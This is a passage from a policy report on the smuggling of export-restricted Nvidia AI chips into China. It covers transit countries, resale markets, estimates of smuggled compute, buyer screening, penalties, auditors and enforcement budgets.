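| Earthmade Computer | None reported | Lui, arrested in October 2026 |
| B300 servers from Taiwan | None reported | Nine people, charged in August 2026 |

Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, with sentencing scheduled for 18 February 2026. In early 2026, Gong and Yuan were awaiting a jury trial in Houston. *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports that in June a federal court in California sentenced a defendant to one year and one day in prison for smuggling AI chips.

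### Why the same countries recur

Malaysia appears in the Florida, Gatekeeper, Earthmade and ALX cases, and Singapore in the last three. Thailand was a transit point in the Florida case, and Hsu's invented customer was supposedly there. Until 19 November 2026, exports to most buyers in these countries needed no license, so an exporter who falsely declared one of them as the destination could usually ship without applying to BIS.

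The destinations were also believable. Malaysia and its neighbors were building large data centers, so another order for several hundred servers did not stand out. Singapore is a major port and a regional base for many technology companies, which often buy goods there for use elsewhere. Freight forwarders in Malaysia and Singapore routinely receive goods and send them on. Most of this trade is legitimate, which makes a small number of diverted shipments hard to find.

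Singapore's government argues that sales figures exaggerate its role. In February 2025, Tan See Leng, a trade minister, told parliament that products physically delivered to Singapore accounted for less than 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue, because companies often pay from Singapore for goods that go elsewhere. Even so, 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue that financial year was about $1.3 billion, enough to buy tens of thousands of chips. Tan said Singapore had no obligation to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, but would not tolerate companies using Singapore to evade them. Later that month, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about the end users. Its home affairs minister said the servers had gone to Malaysia, but he did not know whether they had stayed there.

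In July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring a permit for the export, transshipment and transit of American high-performance AI chips. The permit requirement gives officials a legal basis for stopping a declared shipment, but doesn't help much if smugglers list the chips as adapters in the paperwork.

The license requirement that BIS introduced in November for five countries, including these three, is similarly limited. It makes a false customer in those countries less useful, but it does not address false domestic buyers like Hao Global or cover Canada or Japan, which smugglers have allegedly used already.

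### The resale market in China

Chips that reach China often pass through traders before they reach a user, and these traders can be fairly open about selling them. In July 2025, the Financial Times cited lawyers who said that Chinese law allows companies to trade restricted Nvidia chips if the import duties are paid. US law still prohibits the trade, but American investigators cannot question the traders or search their premises in China. By this stage, the controls on the sales chain have already failed, and the remaining evidence of diversion consists of advertisements, sales contracts and prices.

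The Financial Times found that distributors were selling racks of eight B200s for about 3 million to 3.5 million yuan ($420,000 to $490,000), roughly 50 percent more than similar products cost in the United States. The newspaper estimated that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the US government restricted the H20. At those rack prices, $1 billion would buy about 16,000 to 19,000 B200s, though this only gives an idea of scale because the actual mix included other models.

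A 50 percent premium is evidence that the controls made chips scarcer in China, but also that a determined buyer could still get them. The premium has to pay everyone involved, including front companies, forwarders and traders, and cover the risk of losing a shipment. Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the study on the sales chain, told The Wire China that many smugglers seem to be opportunists, such as legitimate traders who discover that reselling AI chips is very profitable.

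Nvidia says building data centers from smuggled chips makes no technical or economic sense and that it provides no support or repairs for restricted products. This argument is more persuasive for a cluster of 100,000 chips than for one of a few hundred. The AI policy analyst Lennart Heim told The Wire China that schemes of Gatekeeper's size are unlikely to supply the largest training clusters but could supply research institutes or military users running simulations. Nvidia disputes the military risk, saying China has more than enough domestic chips for military purposes.

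### How the H200 licenses changed the incentive

President Trump announced that the United States would allow H200 sales to China on the same day that officials announced Operation Gatekeeper. A company that had been willing to pay smugglers for H200s could now hope to get them legally, with Nvidia's support. By May 2026, BIS had approved about 880,000 chips for China, more than 120 times as many as Hsu had agreed to buy.

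The licenses should reduce what a smuggler can charge for an H200. The US tariff adds 25 percent to the import value of a licensed chip, so if Nvidia passes all of this on, a smuggler has to keep the total markup below about 25 percent to compete on price. Buyers might expect an even lower price because a smuggled chip comes without support. Buyers who could never get a license, such as military institutes, may be willing to pay more.

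The legal supply was unreliable. Very few licensed H200s had arrived by July 2026, Beijing restricted imports, and Nvidia stopped shipments in November. A Chinese company that needed chips quickly may therefore have had reason to turn to smugglers even when BIS had approved its purchase.

The licenses also did not cover the faster Blackwell chips. The Wire China cites a Reuters report in which an unnamed senior US official said that DeepSeek may have trained its latest model on them. The alleged Super Micro scheme included B200s, and the Taiwanese case concerns B300s. Smugglers have a strong incentive to focus on Blackwell chips as long as these are much better than anything Chinese companies can buy legally, so legal H200 sales may simply shift smuggling toward them.

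## Estimating how many chips are smuggled

Nobody keeps a count of smuggled chips, so analysts infer the number from evidence such as court papers, advertisements and trade statistics. The most detailed public estimate, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), combines several kinds of evidence and puts the total between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e through the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered.

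### Adding up documented cases

The most direct method is to list the known smuggling schemes and add up the chips. Epoch AI used indictments and press investigations to list 12 schemes from 2024 and 2025, excluding failed attempts. Together they involved about 157,000 chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s.

Two of the 12 account for almost 90 percent of that total. The servers that Super Micro sold to Company-1 contribute about 141,000 H100e, and Megaspeed contributes about 111,000. Both figures are near the highest estimates the evidence supports. The Super Micro figure includes all $2.5 billion of Company-1's purchases, but prosecutors allege only that most of the servers went to China.

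Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, and Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The Megaspeed entry comes from the difference of about 50,000 chips. These could be in China, but they could also be in a warehouse or on their way to a data center. According to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia business partner Megaspeed denies ‘illegal transfer of AI chips’ to China*, Megaspeed says that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia found no violations.

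A total of this kind is too low if investigators have missed schemes, which they surely have, and too high if allegations are false or the chips never arrived.

In November 2026, The Information made the much larger allegation that a network around Megaspeed had moved about 240,000 chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, to China since 2023. Reuters could not verify it, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. Mint's *Alice Huang used her relationship with Jensen Huang* reports that $4.6 billion of this went through Megaspeed and $2 billion through a Malaysian company, Speedmatrix. But $4.6 billion is also Bloomberg's figure for everything Megaspeed imported, including the chips that Nvidia found in place. The 240,000 may therefore count chips purchased rather than chips that reached China. Replacing the Megaspeed entry with this figure would raise the documented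 total to about 410,000 H100e. Adding it to that entry would probably count some chips twice.

Searching official records for chips by name produces far smaller numbers. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities bought 56 restricted Nvidia chips over about six months for $1.7 million. It also found 50 shipments to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth $13.4 million. At the universities' average price of about $30,000 per chip, those shipments would contain about 440 chips.

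C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, since it counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly. This method misses chips that smugglers declare as adapters. Some of the records are also doubtful. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* notes that the records for several high-value shipments listed no weight or freight cost and had suspiciously round prices.

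### Counting chips on sale in China

Traders who sell smuggled chips in China need customers to find them, so their online listings offer some evidence of how many chips are smuggled. For *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Where sellers stated a quantity, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and listings for individual cards about 400. The researchers inferred a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

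Listings may overstate how many chips traders have, because traders can advertise chips they don't have yet and several traders can advertise the same chips. Listings also omit chips that buyers obtained privately or that traders have already sold. Nor do they show how quickly chips sell, since a trader with 400 chips might sell them in a week or a year.

Journalists have investigated sales by talking to traders. Epoch AI cites a Wall Street Journal investigation that found more than 70 distributors in 2024 and another by the New York Times that found nearly 100. One trader told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. The Financial Times estimated sales of $1 billion over three months of 2025, which equals about 24,000 chips, or the equivalent of 44,000 H100s, if slightly more than half were B200s.

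### Comparing two countries' customs records

An export from Malaysia to China should appear in both countries' trade statistics. A smuggler has reason to hide the shipment from Malaysian officials, who might stop it or tell the Americans. The Chinese importer has less to hide, since the trade is apparently legal in China. Smuggled servers may therefore appear in China's figures but not Malaysia's.

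*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch AI, September 2026) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Differences like this can also arise without any smuggling:

- **Prices.** Import values usually include freight and insurance, while export values don't. This normally explains a difference of a few percent, so it can account for very little of a sixfold one.
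- **Origin.** Customs offices generally record where an import was made but where an export is going next. If a Malaysian-made server travels to China through Singapore, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Singapore. Malaysia does make servers: Super Micro's plant in Johor began shipping in late 2024 and can produce up to 5,000 racks a month, according to TrendForce (2025).
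- **Product codes.** One country may classify a machine as a server and the other as a different kind of computer or as parts. Even published totals from a single country can disagree. For Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, Tom's Hardware gives $1.9 billion and TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) gives $2.4 billion, both citing Taiwan's trade administration.
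- **Transit.** Many countries leave goods that only pass through, or that stay in a free trade zone, out of their export statistics.

The last explanation can also involve smuggling. In October 2026, Malaysian customs officers seized 30 servers with AI chips in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's airport, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). The servers were declared as electric components. If they had left the country, they might have been missing from Malaysia's server export data both because they were mislabeled and because they were in transit.

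The comparison can also miss smuggling. If an importer truthfully declares a server as made in Taiwan, China doesn't count it as an import from Malaysia, even if it came through Kuala Lumpur. The comparison also misses servers that enter China through other countries, or that are falsely described in China as well.

If the whole $3.2 billion gap was smuggled AI servers, it would represent between 64,000 and 180,000 H100e, or about 10 to 27 percent of Epoch AI's median. The low figure assumes a price of $50,000 per H100, which is what one Chinese broker's order cost, and the high figure assumes about $18,000 per H100e, based on the Super Micro entry in Epoch AI's list. This range would be compatible with the median if smugglers also relied heavily on other routes.

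A surge in shipments to Malaysia is even weaker evidence of how many chips left the country. TrendForce relays figures, originally from a social media post, that put Malaysia's imports of Nvidia-type processors at $6.45 billion in the first four months of 2025, more than in all of 2024. Malaysia's new data centers would have needed many of these chips even without smuggling.

### How Epoch AI estimates what nobody detected

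Epoch AI uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which gives each uncertain number a range of plausible values. A computer repeatedly picks a value from each range and calculates the total. The median of these totals is the central estimate, and the middle 90 percent of them form the interval.

The study uses this method to make two estimates, one of chips diverted from the lawful supply chain and one of chips resold in China. The two should roughly agree, since every smuggled chip has to pass through both stages.

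On the diversion side, the calculation is approximately:

smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers went to China, and that between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips did. Taking the midpoint of each range lowers the documented total from 282,000 to about 190,000 H100e. Epoch AI then discounts the reports by about 20 percent for inaccuracy, which leaves about 153,000. Dividing this by the central detection rate of about 25 percent gives about 610,000. The full simulation gives a median of 530,000.

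The detection rate affects the estimate more than any other input. Dividing 153,000 by a rate of 10 percent gives 1.5 million, and dividing it by 80 percent gives 190,000. These results are close to the ends of the study's 90 percent interval for diversion, 180,000 to 1.6 million. The study's main text gives the detection rate as 10 to 80 percent, but a note gives 10 to 60 percent.

The detection rate for chip smuggling can't be measured directly, so Epoch AI looked at the rates for other offenses, such as tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). It expects chip smuggling to be easier to detect than drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender can reveal years of earlier shipments. However, applying a single rate to all schemes may make the estimate too high, because a billion-dollar scheme seems harder to miss than a suitcase of chips. Two huge cases dominate the list,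 and dividing the total by 25 percent implies that investigators missed about three times as much as they found.

The resale estimate multiplies the number of traders by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 traders, each selling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The midpoints are about 75 traders and 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips, using a logarithmic scale because the ranges are so wide. Epoch AI also assumes that traders handle about 82 percent of smuggled chips, since some companies arrange their own smuggling. That raises the total to about 146,000.

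The resale-side estimate for both years combined has a median of 700,000 H100e and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The interval extends higher because a few very large traders could add a lot to the total.

Epoch AI then averages the results of the two simulations, giving more weight to diversion. This produces the headline median of 660,000 and a lower bound of 290,000, which is higher than the lower bound of either simulation alone. Averaging narrows the range because errors in one simulation partly cancel errors in the other, but the two share some evidence. Five brokers appear in both, and the Super Micro servers that the Financial Times found on sale may be the ones in the indictment. The real uncertainty is therefore probably somewhat greater than the interval indicates.

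### What share of China's compute this would be

Epoch AI says that nearly 300,000 documented H100e equal about a quarter of the compute that China imported legally or made itself. That other compute is therefore about 1.2 million H100e, and the smuggled share of the total is:

- Lower bound: 290,000 ÷ (290,000 + 1,200,000) ≈ 19 percent
- Median: 660,000 ÷ (660,000 + 1,200,000) ≈ 35 percent
- Upper bound: 1,600,000 ÷ (1,600,000 + 1,200,000) ≈ 57 percent

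These shares leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. They also depend on peak speed, which undervalues Nvidia's H20. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the 2025 restrictions, yet they count as only about 220,000 H100e.

Epoch AI's customs-based estimates allow a rough check. The median is about 3 percent of the world's AI compute, which implies a world total of about 22 million H100e. China's 1.86 million would be 8 or 9 percent of that. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts China's share of compute since 2022 at about 10 percent, including chips made in China. The two shares are similar, though they cover slightly different periods and come from the same organization.

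### Earlier and later estimates

According to Epoch AI, CNAS judged in late 2023 that smuggling was still fairly small but expected it to grow. There were few cases to count at the time. The same year, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, studied the prospects for smuggling, including how smugglers could move chips by sea, land and air and get them through customs.

By 2025, CNAS had enough reporting to build its own simulation. The simulation modeled small shell companies that bought chips from resellers, and cloud companies that bought far more and sent some of them to China. Its median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, started from that work to estimate the number for 2025. The table gives the medians and 90 percent intervals from Epoch AI's comparison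 of the estimates.

| Year and unit | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | CNAS: 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2024, H100e | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025, chips | Zakaria: 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| 2025, H100e | Zakaria: 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

Epoch AI's median estimate of the number of chips smuggled rises by about two-thirds from 2024 to 2025, but its median estimate of the computing power smuggled triples, because Epoch assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells.

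The agreement between these estimates is weaker confirmation than it looks. Zakaria built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took much of its resale model from CNAS. The estimates also rely on many of the same news reports.

Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and rented chips together provide almost half of China's compute. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips provided about a fifth in November 2026. If both estimates are right, smuggled chips would provide somewhat more than a quarter. Epoch AI's median of 35 percent, applied to the four-fifths that isn't rented, gives a similar figure of 28 percent.

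Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in *No Red Flags* that data from the research firm SemiAnalysis show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ending up in China. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, that would power about 1.1 million H100s. The figure in H100e would be higher if many of the chips were Blackwells, which do more computation per watt. This estimate is above Epoch AI's median but within its range, and it was made almost a year after Epoch AI's cutoff.

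### Nvidia's objections and the official record

Nvidia has disputed the premise of all these estimates. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He argued that servers are too big and heavy to smuggle, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm* reports that he told reporters a Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons. When the AI company Anthropic warned of large smuggling operations, Nvidia accused it of telling "tall tales", according to PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion*.

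The weight argument casts doubt on stories of travelers hiding chips under their clothes, but not on smuggling by freight with false paperwork, since cargo companies move heavier goods every day. Many smuggled chips also come in smaller machines. PC Gamer reported that the eight-chip racks on sale in China were about the size of a large suitcase.

Guilty pleas in the United States rule out Nvidia's claim that there was no diversion, but they don't establish anything close to 660,000 H100e. Hao Global's plea deal covers 1,776 chips believed to have reached China. The $510 million of Super Micro servers that prosecutors specify would add about 29,000 H100e at the average price in Epoch AI's list. Counting only these amounts gives a total near 30,000 H100e, about a tenth of the number in the documented allegations.

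Officials and companies also disagree about individual buyers. US officials reportedly investigated whether DeepSeek obtained Nvidia chips through Singapore, while DeepSeek said it had acquired its chips before the controls, according to Fortune (2025). Malaysian officials acknowledge a transit trade. Reuters' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* reports that Malaysian officials linked at least five cases to one syndicate and seized chips worth more than 100 million ringgit, about $24 million. That is less than 1 percent of the gap in the server statistics, though the seizures came later. Officers may intercept very little, or the gap may have other causes.

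### Data that would narrow the range

Random inspections would help most, because they would replace the guess about how much smuggling is detected. Suppose buyers in Southeast Asia have received one million advanced chips, and inspectors choose 1,000 of them at random from Nvidia's serial numbers. If the owners cannot produce 150, about 15 percent are missing, with a margin of error of roughly 2 percentage points. That implies 130,000 to 170,000 missing chips, a far narrower range than any current estimate gives. In practice, inspectors would have to sample whole sites, which would widen the margin, and they would still need to find out where the missing chips went.

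To make this possible, someone has to know who owns each chip. CNAS proposed that companies notify BIS of every export, reexport and change of ownership, and that chips be able to show they are not in China.

Customs agencies could settle much of the Malaysian question by matching individual shipments instead of annual totals. Serial numbers and weights would show whether a server that entered China had passed through a Malaysian free trade zone under another description. Records from Singapore and Hong Kong would show how many Malaysian-made servers reached China indirectly.

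Chinese AI models are another clue to how many chips are smuggled. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which suggests that six leading models from four Chinese companies show signs that Blackwell chips were used. The companies could have rented the chips abroad or used smuggled ones in China, and the models look the same either way. Rental records from foreign data centers would show how much of the computing took place outside China, and the rest could be used to estimate smuggling.

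## Screening buyers and penalizing violations

Most known smuggling schemes depended on a seller accepting a false story about who would use the chips. US rules require sellers to question suspicious stories, and the government can penalize both smugglers and sellers that ignore warning signs.

### What a seller must ask

BIS sets out an exporter's basic duties in its know-your-customer (KYC) guidance, *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*. A seller must look for "red flags", circumstances suggesting that goods may go to a forbidden user, use or destination. If there are none, the seller can normally rely on what the customer says without verifying it. If there are any, the seller must inquire, and may complete the sale only if the answers explain them. Otherwise it should cancel the sale, or submit the facts to BIS and wait.

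Some of the general red flags fit the chip cases well, such as a customer with little or no business background, or a freight forwarder named as the final destination. BIS added 11 more for AI chips in BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), including these:

- The customer received no advanced chips before October 2022, or received many more afterwards.
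- The only address is a home, and the order is too large for personal use.
- The company has little or no presence online.
- The data center cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run the chips.
- A cloud provider cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

BIS also advised sellers to check when a new customer was incorporated, who its ultimate parent is and where it will install the chips. Several of the red flags explicitly cover domestic customers, which matters because Hao Global bought its chips inside the United States. BIS published this guidance months after Lenovo took Hao Global's orders, but its general list of red flags already included customers with little business background.

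A red flag, such as a first chip purchase after October 2022, is only a reason to ask questions. Many honest AI companies also bought their first chips after that date because they were founded after the controls began.

A seller's liability often depends on its "knowledge". Officials can infer that a seller knew a violation was highly probable if the seller consciously disregarded the facts or deliberately avoided learning them. BIS calls deliberate avoidance "self-blinding" and gives the example of a company telling its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing the end use. Such a policy does not protect the company and usually counts against it when BIS sets a penalty.

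An employee's knowledge can also count as the company's, even if senior managers never hear of it. This could matter in cases like those involving Super Micro and the Taiwanese B300 servers, where prosecutors allege that insiders helped the smugglers. US prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself.

BIS sometimes sends companies "supplier list" and "red flag" letters warning them about particular parties. The supplier list letters generally come with tailored advice on what to look for. A company that ships to one of those parties without further checks would find it hard to claim ignorance later.

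Under the November 2026 rule, BIS now expects suppliers to obtain and keep records of a data center's own customer checks even without a red flag, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

### Why liability weakens after each resale

Suppose a distributor sells 500 chips to a Malaysian reseller, which sells them to a small trading company, which ships them to China. The trading company has broken US law. The reseller may have too, if it ignored red flags. But the distributor saw only a large order from a reseller, which is normal, and it is liable only if it knew diversion was likely. Each additional resale makes the original seller less likely to see signs of diversion.

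US law still applies to the later sellers. Avellar and Grunewald explain that BIS can impose civil penalties on foreign companies on its own, while the Department of Justice pursues criminal cases through indictment and extradition. But a fine may mean little to a company with no US assets, and the evidence is usually abroad. They conclude that tracking every chip through its paperwork isn't feasible, and think document checks are most useful for confirming that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries don't sell directly to prohibited customers.

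In its 2025 guidance, BIS suggested that sellers ask a reseller to name its next customer and to promise that it will pass the EAR's requirements on to later buyers. A buyer that has signed such a promise can't easily claim it didn't know the requirements. But the original seller has no contract with the third or fourth buyer and can't demand its records.

### Who owns the buyer and what it does

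An ordinary KYC check mostly collects a company's name, address, incorporation date and financial statements. For high-risk sales, Avellar and Grunewald propose that exporters also identify the owners, executives and subsidiaries, and check them against government lists of restricted parties. Commercial platforms can do much of this automatically from corporate filings, but they miss owners who do not appear in their data. The check also happens before the sale, so it can't show what the buyer does afterwards.

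The rules leave a gap in ownership checks. Historically, Entity List restrictions did not automatically apply to a listed company's unlisted subsidiary if the two were legally distinct. In September 2025, BIS extended the restrictions to foreign companies at least 50 percent owned by listed parties, but it suspended the change two months later. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. That date matches the end of the US-China trade truce, according to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*, so whether the rule takes effect again may depend partly on diplomacy.

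If the rule takes effect, exporters will have to add up listed parties' stakes. Two listed companies with 30 and 20 percent of a firm would together reach the threshold. The rule would also apply down a chain of companies: if a listed company owns half of firm A, and A owns half of firm B, both A and B would be covered. But the rule depends on ownership alone, so a 40 percent stake would not trigger it, even if it gave a listed company control of the firm's board.

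The suspension matters less for AI chips than for other goods because buyers with a parent in China already need a license, but it matters more when the listed company is based elsewhere. For example, BIS listed Megaspeed and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries by name. If Megaspeed opened a subsidiary in Japan, the listing would not automatically cover it, and a supplier that checked only names would find no match.

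Ownership checks would also have found little wrong with Hao Global, a Texas company buying on behalf of others. Comparing the order with the buyer's business is more promising in that case. The exporter asks what the customer will use the chips for, then checks the answer against business registries, annual reports and financial statements. Janford Realtor, the Florida company with a real estate firm's name, should have failed such a test.

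Avellar and Grunewald nevertheless rate this check's effectiveness as low, because a smuggler can set up or buy a company whose declared business justifies the order. A cloud company like Megaspeed would pass easily. An exporter can make the check stricter by asking how much power the buyer's data center has. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 8,000 H100s need about 11 megawatts, so a data center with a 5-megawatt supply could not run them all. This would catch a buyer whose data center is too small for its orders, but not one that has enough power and resells half its chips.

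### Civil and criminal penalties

BIS can often impose a civil penalty without proving that a company meant to break the law. Prosecutors have to prove that a violation was willful, but the 2018 statute, as enacted, allows up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each criminal violation. BIS can also bar a company from exporting, which may hurt a large manufacturer more than a fine would.

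The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, lists a maximum civil penalty of $374,474 per violation, but the statute allows a penalty of twice the transaction's value if that is higher. The $374,474 figure was not adjusted for inflation this year because a lapse in government funding left a gap in the price data, according to OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*. Hao Global agreed to pay $55.6 million for 2,400 chips. The fixed amount is less than 1 percent of that price, while twice the order's value would be about $111 million. CNAS estimated that several smuggling cases reported in 2024 could each have led to penalties of over $200 million.

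Large companies usually settle. At a congressional hearing in February 2026, David Peters, who leads export enforcement at the Commerce Department, cited settlements of $95 million with Cadence, which makes chip design software, and $252 million with Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking machines. Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push* reports that he agreed larger penalties were key and suggested that they start at four times the value of an unlawful transaction.

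### When smuggling stops paying

A simple illustration shows what such an increase might achieve. Suppose a smuggler buys chips for $10 million and expects a profit of 50 percent, or $5 million. If the authorities catch the smuggler, there is no profit and there is a penalty to pay. Smuggling stops paying on average when the chance of getting caught exceeds:

break-even chance = profit ÷ (profit + penalty)

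With a penalty of four times the shipment's value, this is 5 ÷ (5 + 40), or about 11 percent. The table adds other outcomes. Its first two rows assume the smuggler recovers the cost of the chips.

| If the authorities catch the smuggler | Loss | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of four times the value | $40 million | 11% |
| Penalty of twice the value | $20 million | 20% |
| Chips seized, no penalty collected | $10 million | 33% |
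| Chips not seized, and only $1 million of the penalty collected | $1 million | 83% |

The figures are hypothetical, and a 50 percent profit is probably too high because several intermediaries share the markup. With a 20 percent profit, the fourfold penalty would deter smuggling once the chance of getting caught exceeded about 5 percent.

The last row matters most for front companies. Raising a penalty from $20 million to $40 million makes no difference to a company that has only $1 million. Hao Global had almost no assets, according to the US attorney, so seizing its shipments and prosecuting its owner were more useful than a larger fine would have been.

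The illustration also helps explain why smuggling can persist even if investigators discover a fair amount of it. Epoch AI's central assumption is that about a quarter of smuggled compute is discovered, which is above the break-even chance for both penalties. But its list includes schemes uncovered by journalists, and a newspaper report harms a smuggler much less than a conviction does, while traders in China may face no US penalty.

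### Self-disclosure and rewards for informants

BIS encourages companies to report their own violations in return for lighter treatment. Peters warned at the hearing that heavier penalties should not discourage this. Whether they would discourage it depends largely on how much BIS reduces the penalty for companies that report themselves.

Suppose a company discovers that it unlawfully exported $10 million worth of chips, and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that BIS will find out. A penalty of twice the chips' value would be $20 million, so staying silent costs $2 million on average. If money is its only concern, the company should confess only if it expects a discount of over 90 percent, which would bring the penalty below $2 million. If the penalty were four times the value, silence would cost $4 million on average, but confessing with the same percentage discount would also cost twice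 as much, so the company's choice would stay the same.

Heavier penalties would therefore encourage companies to disclose violations if BIS kept the penalty for disclosed violations low and fixed. If companies doubted that they would get this reduced penalty, heavier penalties would discourage disclosure, because confessing could ruin them. BIS could reserve the highest penalties for deliberate or concealed violations and publish the penalties for honest mistakes in advance. It would need to deny the reduction to companies that confess only because investigators are already close to catching them.

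Rewards for informants instead raise the chance that violators get caught. CNAS proposed a program modeled on the one run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty. The SEC has paid over $2.2 billion since 2011, which implies total penalties of between $7 billion and $22 billion. Senators from both parties introduced a bill for a similar export control program in April 2025, and a Senate panel backed such a program that July, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Panel Backs BIS Whistleblower Program Eyes BIS Budget Increase* (2025).

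If the penalty for a $50 million shipment were twice its value, a reward on these terms would be $10 million to $30 million. A smuggling scheme needs many helpers, such as the workers who allegedly covered Nvidia's labels in New York, and any of them could report it. Rewards are less useful against a front company that can't pay the penalty, unless Congress funds them some other way. CNAS also proposed letting private individuals sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds, as they already can for fraud against the government.

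### BIS's budget and staff

Peters told Congress that BIS had about $191 million in funding in fiscal 2025 and collected about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution. Collections exceeded funding that year, but one settlement can account for much of a year's total. The Applied Materials settlement equals about 90 percent of the amount collected in fiscal 2025.

The budget covers far more than AI chips. CNAS put the enforcement part at $55 million and estimated that smugglers had probably made $140 million from just three reported chip cases. At the same February hearing, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said BIS had only 11 export control officers abroad to conduct end-use checks.

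For fiscal 2026, the administration asked for a large increase in BIS's budget. A House committee proposed $303 million (Export Compliance Daily, *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS*, 2025), and a Senate committee proposed $211 million (Export Compliance Daily, *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version*, 2025). Congress seems to have settled on about $235 million, since ARI's *FY27 BIS PBR Funding Letter* (2026) describes the $450 million request for fiscal 2027 as an increase of $215 million.

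The House Appropriations Committee approved its fiscal 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May 2026 (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The bill would increase BIS's funding, but the committee's *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill Summary* gives no amount, and a committee vote does not provide any money.

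### Private auditors

Avellar and Grunewald think even $450 million would be too little for BIS to carry out all its duties. They propose that BIS accredit private auditors to check exporters' KYC work. BIS already recommends that independent auditors confirm what data centers tell their suppliers, but it has no system for accrediting them.

Under the proposal, exporters would report on each customer that buys more than a set number of chips. BIS's software would compare the reports with licenses and shipping records to find missing reports, and officials would review the high-risk cases. Such an audit can reveal that an exporter skipped its checks or ignored a red flag, but it is less likely to reveal that a customer deceived an exporter that followed the rules, because the auditor may be reading the same false documents.

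Auditors also have a conflict of interest if the exporter chooses and pays them, since a strict auditor may lose the client. BIS partly addressed this problem in its January 2026 rule on H200 exports by barring testing laboratories from having a financial stake in the buyer, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff notes. But a laboratory can still depend on fees from the seller.

BIS could assign auditors itself, pay them from a common fund, and repeat some of their work without warning. Rechecking a random 5 percent of 1,000 audits would mean repeating 50. An auditor that had falsified 20 reports would have about a 64 percent chance of having at least one rechecked, and could then lose its accreditation and all its clients.

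## How intelligence finds diversion and what governments do with it

An auditor may have no reason to doubt a well-forged invoice. Discovering the forgery takes information from outside the sale, such as a bank transfer, a foreign customs entry or a tip from a warehouse worker. The US government collects a lot of this information, but several agencies hold different parts of it, and some of the most useful records belong to companies or foreign governments.

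### What each source can reveal

| Source | Who holds it | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human sources and intercepted messages | CIA, National Security Agency, FBI | The real customer, plans, hidden relationships | Hard to use in public, and rarely proof that chips moved |
| Bank reports | FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime bureau | Who paid whom | Banks don't know what is in the crate |
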